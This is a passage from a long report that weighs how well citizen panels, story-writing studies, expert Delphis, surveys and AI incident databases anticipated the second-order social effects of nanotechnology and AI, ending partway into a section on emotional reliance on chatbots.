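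General concerns such as privacy are hard to score. The briefing described a company that tracked people through the DNA in sewage. Since 2020 many health authorities have monitored sewage for the coronavirus, but to follow the epidemic rather than to find individuals. Police did learn to identify suspects from relatives' DNA on genealogy websites, most famously in California in 2018, and this technique affects people who never gave a sample. A reviewer could credit four panels with foreseeing the technique only by accepting "privacy" as a specific warning.

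The summary also omits an effect that did occur. An American company, Second Sight, made implants that gave some blind people limited vision. After it ran into financial trouble around 2020, more than 350 users could no longer count on repairs or new parts. The panelists had read about bionic eyes, but none of the twelve concerns covers people who depend on implants from a company that may fail.

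### How much the briefing supplied

Researchers at the Center drafted the briefing, and two outside reviewers, one of them from the Danish Board of Technology, checked it for accuracy and balance. It explained the technologies and the existing debates about their effects on society, and included six of the fictional NanoFutures scenes. In one, prisoners carry a drug that is released by radio signal if they cross a boundary, and crossing the outermost boundary releases a fatal dose. In another, people with brain chips learn while they rest but can't sleep properly without a device locked around the head. After reading these scenes and the one about sewage, most people could raise concerns about privacy, civil liberties or the right to refuse without much imagination.

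Panel members also got hints from the questionnaire they were given before they first met. It included questions about whether ordinary families would be able to afford enhancements, whether the government should guarantee access, and whether insurers should pay. Five panels later called for fair access and four raised insurance. The Foresight Institute's *National Citizen's Technology Forum held on nanotechnology* quotes one participant, Stuart Scott, whose impression was that the organisers were interested in transhumanism and in how to allocate things "when not all can afford them".

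The organisers' university had also examined similar questions before. Sarewitz and Karas describe a workshop held in May 2006 to identify the main values and concerns raised by technologies for improving thought. A reviewer could compare the workshop's list with the panels' reports to see what the citizens added.

Many panelists might have worried about cost and privacy without prompting, especially in left-leaning groups. The organisers could have checked this by asking panelists to list their concerns in writing before sending them the briefing or the questionnaire.

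### Questions that moderators ruled off topic

Environmental safety offers a partial check, because the briefing hardly mentioned it. Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011), in *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, studied the online transcripts and interviewed the Madison panel. In two early sessions, panelists from all six sites raised the environment, health or safety in more than 40 comments or questions. They asked how factory workers might be exposed to tiny particles, whether other materials would be as toxic as some carbon nanotubes, and where the waste would go. A Native American panelist from Tempe asked what would happen to her people's traditional medicines if pollution made it impossible to grow the plants.

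The moderators repeatedly replied that these subjects were too broad or off topic, because the forum was about human enhancement. When a panelist from Berkeley mentioned particles from printers, a moderator said that products such as stain-resistant trousers were "out of the discussion". Someone from Madison pointed out that more than 400 nanotechnology products were already on sale. The panelist from Tempe eventually gave up.

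Three panels put environmental harm in their reports even though the organisers had left it out. This is the forum's best evidence that lay people will raise a harm that organisers omit. The harm was already known, though. Scientists and campaigners had been debating the dangers of nanoparticles for years, and several panelists learned about them by searching the internet during the forum. One member of the Madison panel was a journalist who had written about the subject.

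Powell and colleagues asked the national organisers why they had excluded these questions but received no answer. They suggest that the organisers wanted to discuss technologies that had not yet reached the market, and that a narrower subject was easier to manage online. The result resembles what Nordmann warned about, because panelists spent many hours on hypothetical brain chips while moderators discouraged questions about materials that people were already buying. One Madison panelist made the same complaint, saying there were more immediate things to address than whether "our brains are going to be hooked up to wires".

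Delborne had run the Madison meetings, and Powell and Colin had helped there, so these critics had more reason to find fault with the online sessions than with their own. The Madison panel was also unusually well educated. But the transcripts cover every site, and anyone can read the moderators' replies.

### A forum without a client

A 2003 US law called for public discussion of nanotechnology, including citizens' panels. But no official body had agreed to act on the forum's reports, a weakness Guston had also found in the 1997 Boston panel. The organisers promised only to circulate the reports as widely as they could. A year later, several of the scholars involved briefed the Congressional Nanotechnology Caucus, a group of interested members of Congress.

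The panelists noticed the missing link to policy. By the end they felt more competent to discuss politics but slightly less able to influence the government, and Cobb thinks the missing link probably caused that decline. Of the 13 Madison panelists whose interviews Powell and colleagues could analyse, one expected the report to have an impact, five expected none, and the others were hopeful or unsure. Nearly all mentioned that they were taking part in research, and one felt the panel was "more of an experiment than anything else".

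They had good reason to think so. The organisers' handbook presented the forum partly as a test of whether ordinary people could deliberate well about technology. The design also suited measurement better than conversation. Only some of the panelists could type at once in the online sessions. One panelist estimated the share at a sixth, which would give each person about three hours of typing out of eighteen. That leaves little time to work out what a technology might lead to, and people who expect nobody to use their conclusions may not try very hard.

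Arizona State University has continued to hold forums. Its Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO, 2022) describes four on human gene editing, held with Baylor College of Medicine and the Museum of Science in Boston. The National Institutes of Health supported these four, and the organisers planned to use the results to inform policy.

### Working beside laboratory scientists

The citizens' forum did not test the 2002 hypothesis. Panelists wrote recommendations but did not revise scenarios with a laboratory, and the questionnaires measured changes in the citizens, not in scientists' research. The Center's work with laboratories came closer to testing the hypothesis.

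CNS-ASU counts this work among its major achievements in its annual report. The Center reports that conversations with social scientists and humanities scholars had led nanotechnology researchers to make "productive, reflexive decisions", and that this contact had identifiably changed their knowledge, identity and practice. If so, the Center achieved something that van Merkerk's workshops mostly did not. The claim is plausible because a social scientist who works beside a laboratory team can raise a question while someone is choosing a material.

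But the Center was describing its own success to the agency that funded it. Scientists who agree to have an observer are probably more open to such questions than most, and they may describe their decisions differently when they know the observer is interested in social effects. A more reflective decision can also leave the research unchanged. The claim about "practice" matters most for the hypothesis, since people's knowledge and identity can change without affecting the technology.

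Even a clear change of practice might have little to do with second-order effects. A researcher who switches to a less toxic solvent protects colleagues and reduces waste, and can easily see these benefits in the laboratory. The same researcher has much less influence over whether employers will one day expect staff to have implants, because many other laboratories, companies and customers would help decide that, long after the social scientist had left.

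## Scenario exercises, dialogues and surveys about AI

The panelists of 2008 had to imagine brain implants that nobody could buy, whereas most people who have discussed AI with researchers since 2023 could try it first and had some experience to reason from. Participants have written stories about AI, mapped its consequences, rated lists of possible developments and proposed who should prevent a given harm. The results show fairly well what people expect, but few researchers have gone back to check whether they expect the right things.

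### Stories about AI in the news

For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked residents of the European Union to write a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead, in which generative AI harms the news. Generative AI is software that produces new text, pictures, sound or video. The stories were collected in August and September 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. After discarding 20 stories that were off topic and 17 that showed signs of having come from a chatbot, the researchers had a final sample of 119 writers: 35 news consumers, 41 people with experience in journalism, marketing or creative writing, and 43 information technology workers.

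Two of the researchers separately noted the harmful effects in 30 stories, then agreed on a common set of labels. One of them applied these labels to the remaining stories, adding more as new effects came up. They ended with 50 effects in ten themes. Nearly every story included a decline in the quality of journalism. In one story, a man resists AI until nobody calls him with work any more. In another, friends and relatives quarrel because a news service keeps confirming what each of them already believes.

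All three groups named nine of the 50 effects, among them job loss, fake news and polarisation. Two of the three groups named another 21, and only one group named each of the remaining 20. The news consumers were the smallest group but named the most effects, 33, compared with 30 for the technology workers and 26 for the content creators. Eleven effects came from the consumers alone, including mental harm and readers giving up on the news.

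This is weaker support for Sclove's claim that citizens see things experts miss than it appears, because one story was enough to put an effect on a group's list. If the researchers had split the 119 stories into three groups at random, each group would probably also have contained effects that the others lacked. To show that people's roles mattered, they would have to compare the real differences with those from many random splits. The consumers were also young, with an average age of 30, and 21 of the 35 had a degree.

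No story mentioned the environmental harms of AI, which experts had already described. Kieslich and colleagues attributed this partly to their instructions, which directed participants' attention to the news. The introductory material may also have shaped the answers. Before writing, participants read that generative AI can be inaccurate or biased and can fail to credit its sources, and all three problems appeared among the 50 effects. As with the 2008 briefing, nobody can tell how many participants would have thought of these problems unaided.

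### Stories about chatbots

A second group of writers had more freedom. *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) reports on stories by 106 people in the United States, who wrote about the future effects of personal chatbots, good or bad, and explained why these effects mattered to them. Benefits to individuals, such as encouragement or companionship, appeared in 47 stories, but only five described a benefit to society. Harm to individuals appeared in 40 and harm to society in 26.

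Many of the harms came from relying on the technology, even when it worked well. Writers feared that people would lose their creativity, critical thinking and social skills. Some described users who became dependent on a chatbot and isolated from other people. One writer expected this isolation to lower the birth rate, and another thought people would abandon religion. An assessor should keep rare ideas like these, because one person may see a connection that many others miss. But the assessor will need something other than how often an idea appears to tell it from a fantasy.

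Some stories involved chatbots that wrote CVs and application letters, or employers who used chatbots to screen applicants. Kieslich and colleagues mention no story in which employers stop trusting letters and turn to personal contacts. The task may explain this, because a short story about one character has little room for the response of thousands of employers.

The researchers also asked how often the writers had experienced discrimination. Of those who had experienced it at least sometimes, 39% described a benefit, compared with 51% of the others. The gap amounts to six or seven people and was not statistically significant, though people who have experienced discrimination might reasonably expect less from AI, which has a record of treating some groups unfairly.

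The results for race showed the opposite pattern. Harms appeared in the stories of 59% of White writers and 44% of other writers. This difference surprised the researchers and was their only statistically significant result. But they ran 18 tests, checking nine characteristics against both benefits and harms, and chance alone would produce about one significant result at the usual 5% threshold. Assessors therefore cannot safely use either pattern to decide whom to invite.

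### How many of the effects are second-order?

Neither study separated first-order from second-order effects, but the published lists allow a rough count. In the table, an effect is second-order if people or institutions have to change what they do in response to AI, as when a newsroom cuts staff. Direct effects, such as errors and fake pictures, result from the AI's output or its misuse.

| Theme in the 2023 news stories | Effects named | Second-order |
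|---|---|---|
| Media quality | 16 | 4 |
| Labour | 5 | 5 |
| Social cohesion | 5 | 5 |
| Trust | 5 | 3 |
| Well-being | 4 | 0 |
| Legal rights | 4 | 1 |
| Politics | 4 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 0 |
| Security | 2 | 0 |
| Education | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 22 |

By this count, 44% of the effects are second-order. A stricter count might be 18, excluding the four under media quality, such as newsrooms skipping fact-checks to keep up with faster rivals. Six of the chatbot study's eleven broad groups of harms are second-order: lost skills, weaker relationships, over-reliance, and changes in the economy, social cohesion and religion.

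Lay people therefore think of indirect effects even when nobody asks for them specifically. Some writers traced effects through more than one step. Kieslich and colleagues report that the damage to social cohesion in the news stories usually followed from other effects, such as fake news or job losses.

However, labels such as "polarisation" and "mistrust" are too vague to score. A reviewer would have to go back to the stories, which contain characters, places and events. Even then, a story about one journalist's misfortune in 2028 gives no estimate of how many journalists will share it.

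### What has happened since

The news stories were set in 2028, so only a partial check is possible as of late 2026. The table lists six harms for which some later evidence exists, drawn from the two studies.

| Harm named | Later evidence | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the news | In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed an AI-written reading list that included books that did not exist | First |
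| Fake political messages | In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in a primary | First |
| Use of creative work without permission | In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors | First |
| Job loss | Companies describe few layoffs but less hiring | Second |
| Loss of skills | Doctors in Poland found growths in fewer colonoscopies done without AI after they had become used to having its help | Second |
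| Isolation and dependence | In a four-week trial in 2025, people who used a chatbot more were also lonelier | Second |

The evidence for the second-order harms is weaker than for the three first-order harms, which are supported by dated events and, in most cases, someone responsible. The doctors' AI marked suspicious spots on a video and was not a chatbot, so the finding supports only the general idea that people lose skills they stop using. It is unclear from the trial whether chatbots made people lonely or lonely people talked to them more.

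These writers deserve credit for naming the harms but little for originality, because people were already discussing all six in 2023. Early that year, the technology site CNET corrected more than half of its AI-written articles, and by the summer authors had begun to sue AI companies.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its model, Claude, suggests that the writers were right to expect AI to reduce employment but wrong about how. They often described a content creator who loses a job to AI. That does happen: in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a technical support specialist reports being laid off because the company wanted to use AI instead. But when a company simply hires fewer people, the applicants who would have got those jobs never find out, so the harm is much more diffuse than in the stories. The interviews may understate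 dismissals, because the companies were Anthropic's customers and managers may find it easier to talk about hiring less than about dismissing staff.

### Mapping consequences in six countries

Participants in the Global AI Dialogues had to look explicitly for indirect consequences. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags) describes these one-day events, which brought together 284 people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia between July and December 2024. The organisers mixed people by age, gender and knowledge of AI. Most groups had four to seven members and discussed either generative AI or facial processing, which is software that recognises or analyses faces.

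Participants read background material, tried the tools and chose a question, such as what would happen if the police routinely used facial processing. They then drew a map of the direct and indirect consequences, voted on the most significant ones and judged how likely and serious these were. Finally, they imagined a future they would like and worked backwards to the steps needed to reach it.

This procedure suits second-order effects better than a short story does. A group could start with facial recognition cameras, suppose that fewer people then go to demonstrations, and consider how a town council behaves once nobody protests. If the organisers kept the maps and likelihood estimates, with a date attached to each, a reviewer could eventually score them.

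The published results are much more general. Ullstein and colleagues sort the risks of facial processing into five classes: misuse and weak governance, inaccurate results, loss of rights and changed behaviour, economic risks, and environmental risks. When people change their behaviour because cameras may recognise them, that is a clear second-order effect. Nobody in the 2023 news study had thought of environmental risks. However, participants may have taken the idea from cards the organisers handed out, which listed risks from the academic literature. The organisers could have settled this by photographing each map before handing out the cards.

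Participants in India and Germany were more critical of facial processing than those in Bolivia, Nigeria and Japan. Support for regulation varied less. Across the countries, 93% of those who discussed generative AI and 96% of those who discussed facial processing wanted legally binding rules. An assessment based on a panel in only one of these countries would have given a different impression of which risks deserve attention.

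### Who should act against a harm

Naming a diffuse harm does little good if nobody feels responsible for it. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) took ten harms from the 2023 news study and asked lay people in the United States who should act on them and how. Forty people made proposals after reading short stories about the harms written by GPT-4. Merging duplicates left 228 pairs of an actor and an action. Another 86 people rated how far they agreed with each pair and how urgent it was.

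Governments appeared in 27% of the proposals, technology companies in 26% and news publishers in 21%. Among the five proposals rated most urgent for each harm, governments' share fell to 10%, while schools' share rose from 9% to 18%. Raters consistently put bans near the bottom. People named employers and trade unions only in proposals about unemployment.

Some ideas that only one person had proposed received very high ratings, including the idea that technology companies should get users' consent before training AI to personalise what they see. Counting how often people mention an idea is therefore a poor way to judge it. Researchers could find second-order effects the same way, by collecting rare suggestions from one group and having another group rate them.

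An assessment can drop an effect because policy seems less able to influence it. Barnett and colleagues first ranked harms, mainly by severity, and a policy expert on the team then replaced three of the top ten with others that policy seemed more able to influence. The dropped harms were changing job roles, clickbait and a monopoly over opinion. All three were second-order by the count above, though so were two of the replacements. The researchers also set aside proposals that no policy could carry out, such as families stepping in when a relative becomes addicted to AI content. That is reasonable in advice for lawmakers, but relatives may notice harms such as dependence on a chatbot long before any regulator does.

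### What European experts expected

Experts have taken part in similar exercises. In a policy Delphi, organisers question experts anonymously over several rounds to bring out their disagreements. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 policy Delphi on European AI governance with 29 policymakers, academics and staff of campaign groups, think tanks and companies.

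The 22 experts in the first round each chose up to three risks from a list of eight. The most common choices were concentration of power in AI companies (55%), disinformation (46%) and discrimination (41%). Three of the eight risks are second-order: concentrated power, lost jobs and a decline in citizens' knowledge. In written comments, some experts added that dependence on generative AI might weaken people's ability to think, which the chatbot writers also feared.

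The experts doubted that the policies they most wanted would come about. Although 86% of them considered strong global governance of AI by 2030 desirable, only 28% considered it likely. They were similarly pessimistic about new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance, such as citizen panels.

Ojanen and colleagues also compared some answers with later events, which few others have done. They write that events have confirmed several findings, such as the lack of concrete restrictions on large AI models for safety reasons. Only 9% of the experts had expected severe restrictions "in the next few years". But six months after the paper appeared in December 2025, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Reviewers could disagree about whether that was a severe restriction and whether safety was the reason. Judging such forecasts early will also favour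 those who predicted that nothing would happen.

### How participatory are scenario studies?

Scenario methods have become popular among computer scientists. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers published between January 2015 and January 2025 that used scenarios to explore the future of a technology. All but three involved people other than the authors. The table shows how much influence these participants had.

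| Role of participants | Papers |
|---|---|
| Gave feedback or chose among options | 21 |
| Could change what the researchers had prepared | 13 |
| Helped to create the scenarios | 17 |
| Controlled the process as equals or leaders | 5 |
| No participation | 3 |

Of the 59 papers, 56 were participatory in some sense, but the largest group, with 21 papers, only consulted people. Experts wrote all the scenarios in 19 of those 21. Lay participants who rank experts' scenarios can show which ones matter to the public, but they have little opportunity to name effects that the experts missed. People without professional expertise wrote the scenarios on their own in only 12 papers.

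Anticipating risks was the main aim of only ten papers. More often, researchers wanted to learn about people's needs and values, and a scenario can help with that even if it never comes true. Barnett and colleagues recorded who wrote and judged the scenarios and for what purpose, but not whether anyone had compared them with later events. Like the Dutch scenario writers, these researchers have had little reason to make that comparison, so there are many lists of possible effects but almost no data on how many of those effects occurred.

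### Where experts and the public differ

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked AI experts and lay people about the same possible futures. The 119 experts were academics who worked on AI, most of them in Germany, and the 1,100 lay people roughly matched the German population. Each person rated 15 of 71 short statements about the next ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs", for how likely, risky, useful and desirable they were.

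The experts rated the developments as more likely than the public did, with averages of 25 and 13 on a scale from −100 to +100. They also saw less risk (19 against 35) and more benefit (15 against −5). The two groups largely agreed on which developments were more likely (correlation 0.73).

The exceptions are more useful for assessment. The public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would make people lonely, while the experts thought it more likely that AI would favour certain groups of people. Both harms are diffuse, so an assessment that consulted only one group might have underrated one of them. But each statement went to only about 25 experts on average, so the gap on any single statement is uncertain. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, drawing on expert workshops, so the survey can't show what lay people would have raised on their own.

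When judging whether a development was good overall, experts gave its benefits about three times as much weight as its risks, while the public gave them about twice as much. An expert panel might therefore identify a harm correctly and still give it low priority.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between US adults and Anthropic staff. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff answered mostly the same questions in August 2026.

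| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by 2030 | 5% of workers | More than half |
| Average share of their working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% among workers | 75% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

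The public and the staff had similar views of what AI could already do. They also reasoned similarly about its consequences. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. The groups therefore disagreed mainly about what AI would be able to do in the future. When the researchers put the answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US economic growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff.

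If lay people and specialists draw similar conclusions from the same assumption, specialists could supply the assumptions about AI's capabilities and citizens could help work out the consequences. However, the survey is evidence of such agreement only for unemployment, and both groups may share a mistaken idea of how AI affects jobs.

Other surveys show that second-order worries have become common. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), 64% worried about jobs, 56% about becoming unable to think without AI, and 52% about misinformation. Berkowitz's *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (2026) reports that people expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs, based on an October 2026 poll of more than 7,300 adults by the news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience. The same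 month, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026) described a fear that AI will make work less meaningful.

Respondents to such polls usually choose from a list, so they do not identify new effects. But reviewers can use the polls as a baseline for judging whether a panel's warning is new. A citizen panel that warned in 2026 about people losing the ability to think for themselves would be repeating what most Americans already feared.

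### Why underrating AI spoils a scenario

A scenario about second-order effects starts from an assumption about what the technology can do. If that assumption is wrong, even careful reasoning about how people will respond leads to wrong conclusions.

If AI can cover 28% of the working time in an office of ten people, the manager might not replace the next two or three who leave, and the others' jobs would change slightly. If it can cover 75%, two or three people could do the remaining work. The office might then stop hiring beginners, and after some years nobody would have the experience to check what the AI produces. Someone who assumed the lower figure would have no reason to think about how people learn the trade.

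The 2023 news stories may suffer from this problem. Concerns about errors, superficial writing and the loss of a human touch all rest on the assumption that AI writes worse than a journalist. An assessor who expects AI journalism to be good will worry less about misled readers and more about people no longer needing to visit newspapers, because a chatbot can answer their questions about the news.

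Consulting experts does not reliably correct the assumption. In 2022, specialists gave AI less than a 10% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has since underestimated AI's progress in programming. The public tends to expect even less. In the German survey, lay people rated the 71 developments as less likely, on average, than the academics did.

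People who work with AI every day can also overestimate how much it helps them. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR suspects these estimates are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated AI's help. The Anthropic staff, who work for a company that sells the product, may have overestimated their time savings in the same way.

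Since nobody can say in advance which group is right, organisers could have participants work through each scenario twice, once with AI doing about a quarter of the work and once with it doing three-quarters. Some harms would probably appear in both versions, likely including fewer openings for beginners. Researchers could start measuring that decline before people agree on how capable AI will become.

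## AI harms on record compared with harms named beforehand

Some researchers gathered reports of harm AI had already done, while others gathered stories and forecasts about it. The best-known collection of reports, the AI Incident Database, started in November 2020 and held more than 1,200 cases by October 2025 (Hoffmann, 2025, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*). Researchers have since compared lists of expected harms with such records. The comparison works best for sudden, visible harms, because few slow or diffuse ones reach the databases. A reviewer has to look for other evidence of slow or diffuse harms, one effect at a time.

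### What developers and researchers expected

For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) began with model cards, the pages where developers describe an AI model to potential users. They collected about 460,000 cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. The researchers used a language model to extract 2,863 distinct risks from the remaining sections, then checked the results by hand.

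They compared the developers' warnings with 967 risks from an MIT repository, which draws on academic and industry lists, and with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database. The table covers five of the seven categories and gives the share of each source that fell into each one. The developers' shares count every mention, including copies.

| Kind of risk or harm | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
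|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud and manipulation | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The other two categories (bias or toxic content, and technical failure) made up about 80% of the developers' warnings but only half of the incidents.

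Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use, probably because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour. The figures support this for developers but not for researchers, since malicious use made up 17% of the researchers' list.

The comparison also shows what experts paid attention to, not what they foresaw. If only one entry in a thousand describes criminals imitating a relative's voice to ask for money, the list still includes that scam, so a share of mentions is not a hit rate. The model cards run to July 2024 and many of the incidents are older, so some of the warnings came after the harm.

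Some entries were too vague to be useful. One developer warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which might lead to fraud, a forged political speech or no harm.

The gap in socioeconomic harm has two possible explanations, and the database would look the same under either. Rao and colleagues think that such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace, so journalists report them less. Alternatively, researchers may have exaggerated them.

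### Warnings that companies gave their investors

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares AI incidents with the dated reports in which companies listed on US stock markets must regularly tell investors about serious risks to the business. It covers 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had filed such a report both before and after. The researchers sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types and checked whether each incident's type of harm had appeared in a filing before it happened.

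In 852 cases, or 45%, the company had warned beforehand of the type of harm that occurred. The rate was 62% for system failures, such as errors, malfunctions and security weaknesses, but 1% for what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the supply of news and the concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had not warned of that type of harm and did not add it to its next filing.

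A company that names many types of risk will get some right by luck. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the types of harm among each company's incidents within each year. Luck alone would have produced hit rates of 54% for system failures and 29% for social system harms, so it cannot explain why the actual rate for social system harms was 1%.

The law can explain much of this result. A company has to report only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a newspaper that loses readers because a search engine changes can seldom make the company pay. Alphabet's staff may have foreseen the harm, so the result is poor evidence about foresight. It does show that a regulator who relied on these filings would learn almost nothing about harms to society.

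The 45% figure is also generous, because a general sentence about a company's AI often counted as a warning. Nobody calculated the precision, which matters because companies began to name more types of risk after the release of ChatGPT. The share of incidents whose type never appeared in a filing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but the longer lists of risks could alone explain much of that drop.

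### Who got hurt by generative AI

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, read reports of 499 incidents and recorded what harm occurred, who suffered it and what had gone wrong. The table shows the most common failures, and an incident could have more than one.

| What went wrong | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone used AI to do harm | 198 |
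| Developers collected or used data improperly | 86 |
| Someone used AI where others expected human work | 80 |
| The AI stated something false as fact | 56 |
| The AI failed to behave as users expected | 36 |

Many of the malicious cases involved deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of a person's face or voice. Criminals imitated company executives to steal money, and others made pornographic images of people without their knowledge.

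Most incidents hurt people who were not using the AI. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents with all kinds of AI found the opposite. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself, though journalists' interest in deepfakes may account for some of it. Either way, a developer who consults only customers will not hear from most of the victims in these reports. This supports Sclove's complaint that assessors forget people who do not use a technology.

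The researchers attributed only six incidents to a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use. They worked from public reports and could not tell what developers had expected, so the true number may be higher. Still, fraud and forged pornography are old crimes, so naming them beforehand did not require unusual foresight.

Li and colleagues describe a harm, overburdening, that was missing from the earlier lists they reviewed. Several magazines, for example, received so many poor stories written by AI that their editors closed online submissions. The term also covers floods of job applications. The closures are a clear second-order effect because they were the editors' reaction to the AI-written stories. The people most likely to suffer were new writers who did not know an editor personally.

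The counts include some harms that may never have happened. When a report left the outcome unclear, the researchers assumed the worst. For example, a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, and the researchers recorded the case as though the advice had been wrong.

### Why diffuse harms rarely become incidents

The founders of the AI Incident Database took their idea from aviation, where investigators examine each accident and publish what they learn. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) explains that AI has no such investigators in most fields, so the database depends on news reports. The database therefore seldom includes harms that no journalist has written about.

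Journalists and the database's editors both need an event to report. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* how hard it is to record harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them. The editors did include a report that YouTube had recommended videos about election fraud mostly to people who already doubted the result, though it is unclear whether any single viewer was harmed.

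In the Netherlands, an algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse thousands of families of benefit fraud, and some of their children went into foster care. Although the case is well documented, the editors could not say exactly when the harm began or whether it has ended.

Physical or financial damage is easier to record than other kinds of harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, and notes that data on tangible harm is more consistent. Whoever records a harm must also judge whether it would have happened without the AI. Investigators can often determine this after a car crash, but a man who sees less of his friends after a year of talking to a chatbot may not know whether that would have happened anyway.

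Hoffmann says some harms rarely appear as single incidents, such as harms to relationships from AI companions and to education from overreliance on AI. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, also warns that slow harms such as dependency are probably undercounted. It includes no accounts directly from children, because every report came through a journalist, lawyer, official or company.

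According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), people report so few AI harms that a database's total is probably a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. For a diffuse harm, that minimum may be close to zero, in which case a regulator can't use it to estimate the harm's size.

Posts on social media fill part of the gap. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts and found 575,000 about harm from AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Many of these posts expressed ordinary annoyance, and in a check of 50 selected posts, about 15 did not describe an AI harm. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more often American than people in general.

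These posts can reveal harms that newspapers do not report, but only if the writer has noticed them. More than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the writer. An applicant who was not offered an interview because employers had come to rely on personal contacts would not know the reason, and so would not post about it. News reports and Reddit posts therefore cannot show how common the following three effects are.

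### Emotional reliance on chatbots

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum came across emotional reliance by accident in the 1960s. At MIT he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him build it, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private. In 1976 he published a book arguing that computers should not take over roles that call for human understanding.

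The earliest relevant participatory exercise took place in Britain in 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT. The Royal Society, the national academy of science, commissioned it, and Ipsos MORI reported the results in *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017). Members of the public met for weekends in Birmingham and London and for evenings in Oxford and Huddersfield. When they discussed social care, they feared that relying too heavily on machines would reduce human involvement and emotional contact.

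That was partly right. They imagined care services replacing staff with machines, but many of today's users have chosen to confide in a chatbot at home. The organisers had also supplied social care as one of the examples.

Hwang reports in *The Future of Humans Seen Through the Future of Social Robots* that South Korea's government later used a citizen forum to help assess social robots. Reviewers could check whether those citizens expected people to become attached to the robots.

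Later panels were more direct. In 2025, young Canadians at a forum run by Gen(Z)AI named emotional dependence that worsens isolation. That November, an assembly of forty randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland, described in EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, urged everyone to keep human friends. By then, bereaved parents had sued chatbot companies, so these panels confirmed a known worry.

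The evidence on how common emotional attachment to AI is remains mixed. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment in a given week. OpenAI chose the definition and made the estimate itself, and the figure excludes apps designed for companionship.

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the four-week trial in which heavier users were also lonelier. On average, the 981 participants ended slightly less lonely than they began, though they also spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show how they would have fared without one. In experiments led by researchers at Harvard Business School, a conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as a conversation with a person.

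These results conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot might comfort someone this evening and still make that person less likely to phone friends over the next two years. No trial has lasted long enough to test this. It is also unclear whether time spent with chatbots replaces time with friends or time people would have spent alone.

Rowe and colleagues found that users grieve when a company changes or withdraws an AI companion, a related harm that was missing from every expert list they reviewed. They counted about 8,500 user posts about this grief, with surges in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced its model GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently. But users of Replika, a companion app, had mourned in much the same way in early 2023 after its maker removed some features, so an attentive expert could have added the harm two years earlier.

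### Loss of skill

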